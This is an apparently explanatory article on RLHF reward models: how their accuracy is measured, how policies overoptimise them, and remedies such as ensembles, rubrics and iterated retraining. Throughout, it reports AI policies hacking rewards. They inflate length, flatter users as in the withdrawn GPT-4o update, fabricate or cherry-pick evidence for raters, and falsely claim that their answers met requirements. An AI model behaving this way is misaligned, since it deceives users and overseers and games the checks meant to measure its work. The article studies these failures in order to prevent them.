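Reward variance measures the size of the gaps between rewards but doesn't identify which errors matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify errors by their effect on training. The examples below apply their classes to condolence notes.

| Error | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the top score | Harmful: the policy learns to write it | A flattering, insincere note scores highest |
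| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it | A cold two-line note scores slightly above average |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Usually harmless: training discourages the answer anyway | A callous note scores −1 instead of −3 |
| An answer the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless: it barely affects training | A note in Latin scores highest |
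| A mediocre answer, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Helpful: the policy doesn't get stuck on it | A bland greeting-card verse scores as low as a callous note |

To see how an error can help, suppose the policy writes an excellent note 2% of the time, a bland one 18% of the time and a bad one otherwise. These probabilities are invented. The true values are 1 for an excellent note, 0.8 for a bland one and −1 for a bad one, as in a simulation by Shang and colleagues.

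With accurate scores, the average is −0.636. The excellent note has a slightly larger advantage than the bland one, 1.636 against 1.436, but the policy writes the bland note nine times as often. Multiplying advantage by probability gives 0.033 for the excellent note and 0.258 for the bland one, so the bland note's logit grows almost eight times as fast. As the policy writes the bland note more and more often, the average score approaches 0.8 and the excellent note's advantage shrinks toward 0.2, which slows the excellent note's growth further.

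If the reward model wrongly gives the bland note −1, only the excellent note scores above average, and the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that accurate scores can delay the policy arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

This proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that have nothing in common. In a real network, learning to write bland but kind notes probably makes excellent ones more likely too. Shang and colleagues find that a mediocre answer doesn't necessarily block progress when it resembles the best one. Real training also estimates gradients from small samples. A group of eight notes would include an excellent one only about 15% of the time. In the other groups, the reward model with the helpful error would score every note equally low, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

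The same reasoning applies to partial credit from a rule-based verifier. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each had two checkable constraints. When one constraint was much easier, a policy given half a point for each could learn only the easy one, while a policy rewarded only for meeting both could learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. But in some cases with one much easier constraint, the policy learned both constraints with partial credit and failed to with the all-or-nothing reward, so both schemes are worth trying.

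### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to modify ranking accuracy. Under their harm-aware accuracy, a reward model gets an item right if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the chosen answer, average score of the policy's own answers)

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's notes an average score of 1.2. If it gives the chosen note 0.5 and the rejected one 0.9, it gets no credit under ordinary accuracy but does under this measure, because both score below the average and training would discourage them. If it gave the rejected note 1.6, it would get no credit under either measure.

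Harm-aware accuracy can therefore never be lower than ordinary accuracy on the same items. It can also overstate a reward model's quality. If the chosen note is excellent but scores below average, training moves the policy away from it, but the measure counts no error. If a strong policy's answers score higher than everything in an old benchmark, every reward model gets close to 100%.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and ArmoRM again stood in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually gave a gain closer to the best available. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to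 write didn't consistently help.

Even so, the correlations with the gains stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the results for any one policy are weak evidence that the measure works. The improvement is more convincing because it also appeared on a second set of prompts, with another reward model as the standard of quality, and when a GPT model judged the policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's answers predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on answers to the training prompts.

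### The accuracy paradox

Before these explanations appeared, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and the researchers varied accuracy by training each kind for different numbers of steps.

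Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to very accurate reward models. Reward variance explains only part of the pattern, because the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

The evidence for a general paradox is weak. Three other reward models judged the policies, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models used for training. Their errors may partly explain why a policy trained with a moderately accurate reward model scored highest. All the questions came from one dataset, and all the reward models had the same architecture. The positive correlations that Wen and colleagues found are also evidence against a general paradox.

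### Designing a benchmark around overoptimisation

Another approach keeps ranking accuracy but designs the benchmark to predict training results, as Frick and colleagues did with PPE. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmark designs that predict how far a reward model's scores drift from true quality.

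They had a policy write 1,024 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. As a reward model chose from larger and larger samples, they fitted one curve to its scores and another to the true quality of its choices. Their measure is

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve

A γ of 0 means that the curves match. Across 14 reward models, γ was closely related to the results of PPO, with an r² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) above 0.7. But computing it takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested which of 16 cheaper benchmark designs predicted it best. These are five of them, with results for one of their two policies:

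| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One human solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

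The original RewardBench used the design in the first row for mathematics. Its human-written solutions often skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the rewritten ones average 407. Removing such differences in style made the largest improvement, and adding more wrong answers helped further. The fourth row has the same format as RewardBench 2.

Kim and colleagues warn against making γ the goal. One design had an r² of close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. They tested only mathematics, where answers can be checked against a known result. Tact can't be checked this way, so a developer would need people or another reward model to supply the true curve.

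### The data each measure needs

Ranking accuracy is the easiest of these measures to compute because a public benchmark supplies the answers and the labels. All the others, except Kim and colleagues' less compute-intensive designs, require answers from the policy the developer intends to train.

| Measure | Answers needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | A benchmark's answers | Which answer is best |
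| Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | Two or more per prompt from the policy | Which answer is best |
| Reward variance | Several per prompt from the policy | None |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Labeled answers, plus several per prompt from the policy | Which of the labeled answers is best |
| γ | About 1,000 per prompt from the policy | The true quality of each answer chosen |

A developer could estimate reward variance by scoring 16 answers to each of 200 training prompts, or 3,200 answers in total. To compare reward models, the developer would need to put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts. The developer could also use the same answers to compute the average used in harm-aware accuracy.

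Labels are harder to get. For condolence notes, people would have to compare pairs written by the policy, and compare new pairs once training had substantially changed how the policy writes.

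## What happens when a model is trained too long against a reward model?

When a model is trained too long against a reward model, its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. How soon the answers start to get worse depends on the reward model's size, how much preference data it was trained on, and the optimisation method.

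### The first measurements

Finding that turning point requires measuring true quality many times during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) defined true quality as the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, instead of using human judgments. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

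Two simple curves fitted the gold scores. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data:

best-of-N sampling: true score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting policy's average score is 0. The constant a governs the early improvement and b the later decline. Best-of-N sampling selects among the policy's answers without changing the policy. The distribution of answers the user receives does change, and its KL divergence from the policy is log N − (N − 1)/N.

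Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The best-of-N curve then peaks at d = a / (2b) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain, and the true score wouldn't fall back to zero until N reached about 24 million. Best-of-N sampling at ordinary sizes therefore carries a fairly low risk of over-optimization.

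Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. With the same a and b, the second curve would peak at a KL divergence of about 400, though this only illustrates the shape because the real coefficients differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

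The team chose the form of the best-of-N curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve also fit when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher true scores and had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results substantially, but training for four passes on the same data made no difference.

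A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

### Why the true score falls

Random error in the scores can't explain the decline in quality. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. Optimization then improves quality by only half as much as it raises the score, but a higher score still means a better response on average.

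Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization mainly to the change in the policy's answers during training. Suppose that 60-word condolence notes usually beat 15-word ones in the preference data, and the reward model learns that longer is better. This rule works until the policy writes 400-word notes. The data contained few notes that long, so the reward model had little chance to learn that they are worse.

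A reward model's error does harm only if it favors answers that optimization can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-N sampling can do no harm. The paper also cites an analysis that found four possible courses for true quality: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

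### Results with newer models

Quality also rises and then falls in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's judgments. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70B reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With M for the number of comparisons, the highest true score each proxy reached closely followed

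peak gain = a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are again fitted constants. This is very slow growth. By the formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has arrived by about 10,300, and the other half takes nearly 290,000 more. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies.

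In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO to train policies on Qwen3 judges' choices between pairs of freshly written stories. A 32B judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard and ranked the training checkpoints by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Across eight pairings of policy and judge, policies fell from their peak by an average of 60 Elo when the judge gave its verdict directly and 130 when it reasoned first. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version's stories to the final version's about 85% of the time. A policy trained with the same 4B judge before that judge was fine-tuned ended higher, at 542.

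Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. But policy size mattered more than it had for GPT-3. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. A stronger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

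All these gold standards are also models, so they may share mistakes with the proxies. A proxy could then look safer than it is, because the gold model would reward the same exploit.

The decline doesn't always appear within a given range. *APLOT* (2025) used 8B reward models trained on 40,000 pairs to choose answers, and a 27B reward model to supply the true score. When the 8B model was trained with the method *APLOT* proposes, the true score rose across the whole range tested. This was a best-of-N test, though, so it is weak evidence about a long reinforcement learning run.

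### What scores tend to overvalue

Length is the best-documented example. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens after GRPO training against a reward model. With a reward that took length into account, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model didn't need the extra length to improve.

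Testing a reward on old answers can miss a length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own answers.

A policy can produce formatting and stock phrases just as easily, and formatting also inflated a policy's results in *Nemotron-Cascade*. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when the gold judge's ratings peaked. A judge that only compares two answers to one prompt can't detect repetition across prompts. A condolence service could have the same problem, since a family that received six similar notes might find them hollow even if each was fine on its own.

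Copying the expected wording can also raise a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a system that optimized a prompt instead of a policy. One change that imitated this wording raised the measured quality of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but didn't improve the model's precision at identifying defects.

Agreement with the user is harder to correct because people often like it. A reward model trained on their choices can learn that people usually prefer the flattering answer. Policies can also learn to deceive hurried raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which policies trained with RLHF fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote less readable code that passed the raters' tests.

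At the extreme, researchers have found that some LLM judges accept answers with no content at all.

### DeepSeek-R1: only the last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that preference rewards were used only in the last 400 training steps because of the risk of reward hacking. A graph in the paper shows the helpfulness reward trending upward during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, get worse.

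DeepSeek had already taken precautions against biased scores. It made the chosen and rejected answers in its preference data similar in length overall, dropped pairs whose scores were too close, and applied the helpfulness reward only to the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Matching lengths evidently did not prevent reward hacking.

The graph is weaker evidence about performance on the general requests that the reward model was built to score. Programming is a different skill, and a policy can lose it through lack of training as well as through exploiting a reward. DeepSeek also doesn't report results for other cutoffs, so 400 steps is a sensible precaution for its own system, but other systems may need a different cutoff.

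### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began a rollback to the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

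The update made several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial couldn't provide an independent check because it also measured what users liked.

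This case differs from training on a general reward model in three ways. First, the ratings came from the people the model was talking to, who may enjoy being agreed with, while preference data usually come from labellers or language models comparing two answers. Second, a thumbs-up applies to one answer and doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another. Third, OpenAI blames the balance among several rewards, not long training against a single one, so a developer who adds a new reward could cause a similar problem in a run of normal length.

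### Penalizing distance and stopping early

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It only made the true score level off sooner, and policies at the same KL divergence had the same true score with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

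A strong penalty can also block useful changes. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β, which in DPO also controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy peaked at about 380 Elo with the strictest value, 0.1, and at 1,122 with the loosest, 0.002. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the loosest setting might do worse in a longer run.

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed but not whether the change is good. Learning to open every note with the same flattering phrase may increase it only a little, while learning to write much better notes may increase it a lot.

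The amount of preference data gives some guidance on how far to go. In a simplified model where true quality follows a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so a KL allowance above 7.6 can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data would raise that threshold by only 2.3. Real values of p are unknown, so the formula is less useful for setting the allowance than for showing that it should grow slowly as data is added.

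Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the decline. It adds almost no work to training, but the developer needs a separate measure of quality to choose the checkpoint. The reward can't serve as that measure, because in Lai and colleagues' experiment it rose steadily while the policy collapsed. The best stopping point also varies. For the story-writing policies, it ranged from step 130 to the end of training. Stopping early avoids the decline but doesn't raise the peak.

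### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they don't all make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The scores below are invented, and the last column subtracts half the variance.

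| Note | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0, 2.2, 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Sincere | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

One reward model overrates the flattering note by enough to give it a higher mean score than the sincere note. Both of the other methods rank the sincere note higher. However, they can also penalize an excellent but unusual note if the reward models score it differently.

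No ensemble method helps when all the members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and found that they reduced reward hacking, but several real exploits survived. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles resist reward hacking better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. So three public reward models built on the same Llama checkpoint probably offer much less protection than three separately pretrained ones would. An ensemble also multiplies the computing needed to score each answer.

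### Correcting for length

Developers can correct for length in the preference data (as DeepSeek did), in the reward model, or during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a reward model with two outputs. Training makes one output correlate with length and the other not, and the developer uses only the second as the reward. This brought the second output's correlation with length close to zero with little loss of accuracy, and it improved policies when they were compared at the same answer length.

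Other corrections work less well. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had the lowest correlation of those compared, but it was still 0.468 on RM-Bench. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 on a reward model already trained to have no length bias.

Even a successful correction deals with only one feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias shifts optimization pressure toward others. If longer notes no longer score higher, the policy may start adding headings or praise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction in DPO changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

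### Retraining on the policy's new answers

A more direct remedy is to collect preferences on the answers the policy writes now and train the reward model again. If the policy has begun to write 400-word notes, people can mark them as worse. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final true score by

b · d · log k

The second round adds 0.69 b·d, the third 0.41 b·d and the fourth 0.29 b·d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round starts from the policy the previous round produced.

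Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF, using a 7B gold reward model to provide the true score and much smaller policies and proxy reward models. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. After one round, the true score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. Retraining prevented this collapse when each round restarted from the original policy, and it worked best when the proxy reward model was trained on the preferences from all rounds so far. The gains shrank over successive rounds, and for most methods they leveled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

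Averaging the reward models from different rounds wasn't significantly better than using the latest one, but with larger proxy reward models, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the data.

Wolf and colleagues also found that overoptimised policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it discards earlier training. These policies had only 410 million parameters, so larger ones may recover more easily.

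The gold model produced the new labels, so getting them took almost no effort. For condolence notes, people would have to do the labeling. At a minute per pair, one person would need about 17 hours to make 1,000 comparisons in each round.

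## Do rubrics and reasoning judges give a safer signal than a single score?

Rubrics and reasoning judges give a somewhat safer signal than a single score, but policies learn to exploit them too. Their clearest advantage is that they leave a written record. When a judge marks a list of criteria, the developer can see which criterion the policy is exploiting and rewrite it instead of retraining a reward model.

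### Turning a rubric into a reward

A person or a language model writes a few criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight. A judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. With w for a criterion's weight and c for the verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), the usual reward is a weighted mean:

reward = sum of w · c over all criteria / sum of w over all criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rubric reward is the same as an ordinary verifier's reward when the only criterion is that the answer matches a reference.

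Suppose the rubric for the condolence note has four criteria: the note has fewer than 80 words, avoids the word "loss", expresses sympathy, and says something specific about the person who died. Gunjal and colleagues give "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0 and "important" ones 0.7. If the first three are essential and the last is important, the weights add up to 3.7. The stiff note meets only the three essential criteria, so its reward is 3.0 / 3.7, or 0.81.

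| Note | Criterion it fails | Rubric reward | GRPO with rubric | GRPO with single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, follows both rules | None | 1.00 | +1.39 | +0.62 |
| Stiff, follows both rules | Specific detail | 0.81 | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Warm, contains "sorry for your loss" | Banned word | 0.73 | −0.25 | +0.89 |
| "She was 91. These things happen." | Sympathy, specific detail | 0.54 | −1.39 | −1.67 |

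The last column repeats the earlier results for the reward model's scores. Unlike that single score, the rubric discourages the note with the banned word. It also discourages the callous note, which would have passed on word count alone.

But the result depends on the judge. A lenient judge might accept "She was 91" as a specific detail about the person who died. The callous note's reward would then rise to 0.73, the same as the reward for the warm note with the banned word.

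Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no criteria are easy to combine but coarse. Written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a number, and graded levels fall in between. Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria.

### How much did rubrics improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria each. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Its rubric has criteria for using the right formula, giving a safe dose for the first four hours, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

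Training worked better with one overall rating from a judge that had read the rubric than with the weighted mean. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric, the overall rating produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

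A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The policies here trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and answered 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw when rating an answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

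Of the 12 points gained, 7.8 come from showing the judge a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that reference into a rubric. The weakest rubrics beat the reference answer by 0.3 points, which doesn't support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even these rubrics are significantly better. In another of their comparisons, what appears to be the recipe from the last row scores 37.2, so differences of about a point may be noise.

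GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also scored the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so some of the 31% gain on HealthBench could come from policies learning which flaws GPT-4o-mini fails to penalize. The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have known answers.

### What a reasoning judge costs

Reasoning judges, also called generative reward models, can be pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, so the developer has to convert wins and losses into rewards.

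Pairwise judging can also take many more calls than pointwise judging. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt, which a pointwise judge can score in 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer it reads first. Comparing each answer with one fixed response, as StepFun does, takes 16.

Each judgement also takes more computation than a score from an ordinary (scalar) reward model, which outputs a single number. For a 100-token prompt and 500-token answers, a scalar model processes the prompt and one answer, 600 tokens, in one pass through the network. A pairwise judge processes the prompt and both answers, 1,100 tokens, and then writes its reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 2,048 tokens for that reasoning during training.

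At that limit, the judge processes about five times as many tokens as a scalar model of the same size. The difference in time is usually much larger, because the judge needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Developers can reduce the delay by judging many answers in parallel, but this requires more hardware.

Rubrics can further multiply the number of judge calls. With an average of 7.5 criteria and 16 answers per prompt, a judge that considers each criterion separately needs 120 calls per prompt. Marking the whole rubric in one call reduces this to 16, though the judge then has to keep track of all the criteria at once.

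Some of this work doesn't need a language model at all. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) give a pointwise judge a Python interpreter, so it can count words or search for a banned one instead of guessing from reading. Their rubrics separate hard rules from principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. The reward is

number of hard rules met + sum of principle grades / (101 × number of principles)

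The second term is always below 1, so style can't make up for breaking a rule. But if the two stated limits are the only hard rules, the callous note still scores higher than the warm note that says "loss". To prevent this, the developer would have to make sympathy a hard rule too.

Liu and Wang's 4-billion-parameter models trained better policies on average than 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric judges. Under GRPO with the most accurate of these pairwise judges, the policy learned to state that its answers met the requirements, and it followed checkable instructions less well than before training.

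### Explicit steps need their own supervision

Training a judge only on its final choice can encourage spurious correctness, where the judge picks the right winner for the wrong reason. Suppose the judge prefers a 95-word condolence note because it is longer, then falsely claims that the note is within the word limit. If the preference data also favor that note, training rewards the choice and reinforces the false claim.

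Chen and colleagues measured the effect against the human comments in HelpSteer3. Their judges write criteria, compare the two answers on each criterion, and then pick a winner. All of them first learned the format from examples by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded either the final choice alone or the steps as well:

| Training after the examples | Right winner | Right verdict on each criterion | Criteria match people's reasons |
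|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 58.6 | 30.2 |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9 | 54.3 | 27.4 |
| Supervision of the steps too | 76.7 | 65.8 | 35.3 |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner made its choices more accurate but worsened every step that was supposed to lead to them. A developer who looked only at ranking accuracy would have missed the decline.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate 4B model to supervise the judge's verdicts. It compares two answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's other verdicts or its final choice. For the 95-word note, it would consider only the word limit. The judge earns a reward based on the share of its verdicts that agree with this model's. To train the choice of criteria, the judge rereads its own evaluation alongside a good rubric, and training strengthens the parts that the rubric makes more likely. The 4B model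 and the good rubric are used only in training.

When the judge learned from the good rubrics but got no reward for individual verdicts, those verdicts were 56.5% accurate. Better criteria alone evidently don't stop a judge from filling in verdicts to suit its choice. Another language model measured this accuracy by interpreting the human comments, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference.

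The choice of reward model had a modest effect on the trained policy. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from different reward models. The trained model averaged 48.8 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval with their supervised 8B judge and 47.1 with a scalar Skywork model. Because they used DPO, the comparison doesn't show whether the judge is harder to exploit under PPO or GRPO.

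### Testing the claim of safety

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a rise in the reward could mean that the answers improved or that the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

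Every 25 training steps, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had rejected at the last check but now accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If a condolence note newly earned credit for sympathy (weight 1.0) and for a specific detail (0.7), and the whole panel rejected the detail, the rate would be 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%.

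| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were wrongful acceptances. But a judge can mistakenly change a verdict from no to yes even when the answer hasn't changed, so newly accepted criteria contain a higher share of mistakes than verdicts overall. That share would also rise if real progress slowed while the mistaken changes continued.

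Other evidence makes exploitation the more likely explanation for most of the rise. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's reward had leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

The judges' mistakes fall into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting an answer with something it had only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. Counting "She was 91" as a personal memory would belong to the last group. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer mistakes of each type but still makes all three.

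Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

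### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. Because the same three models judged both times, grading errors by the training judge can't fully explain the reversal.

On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. LLM judges often favor long answers, which makes their preference for the starting model's shorter ones more convincing. No humans compared the answers, though, and the team trained only one policy in each setting.

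A possible cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly.

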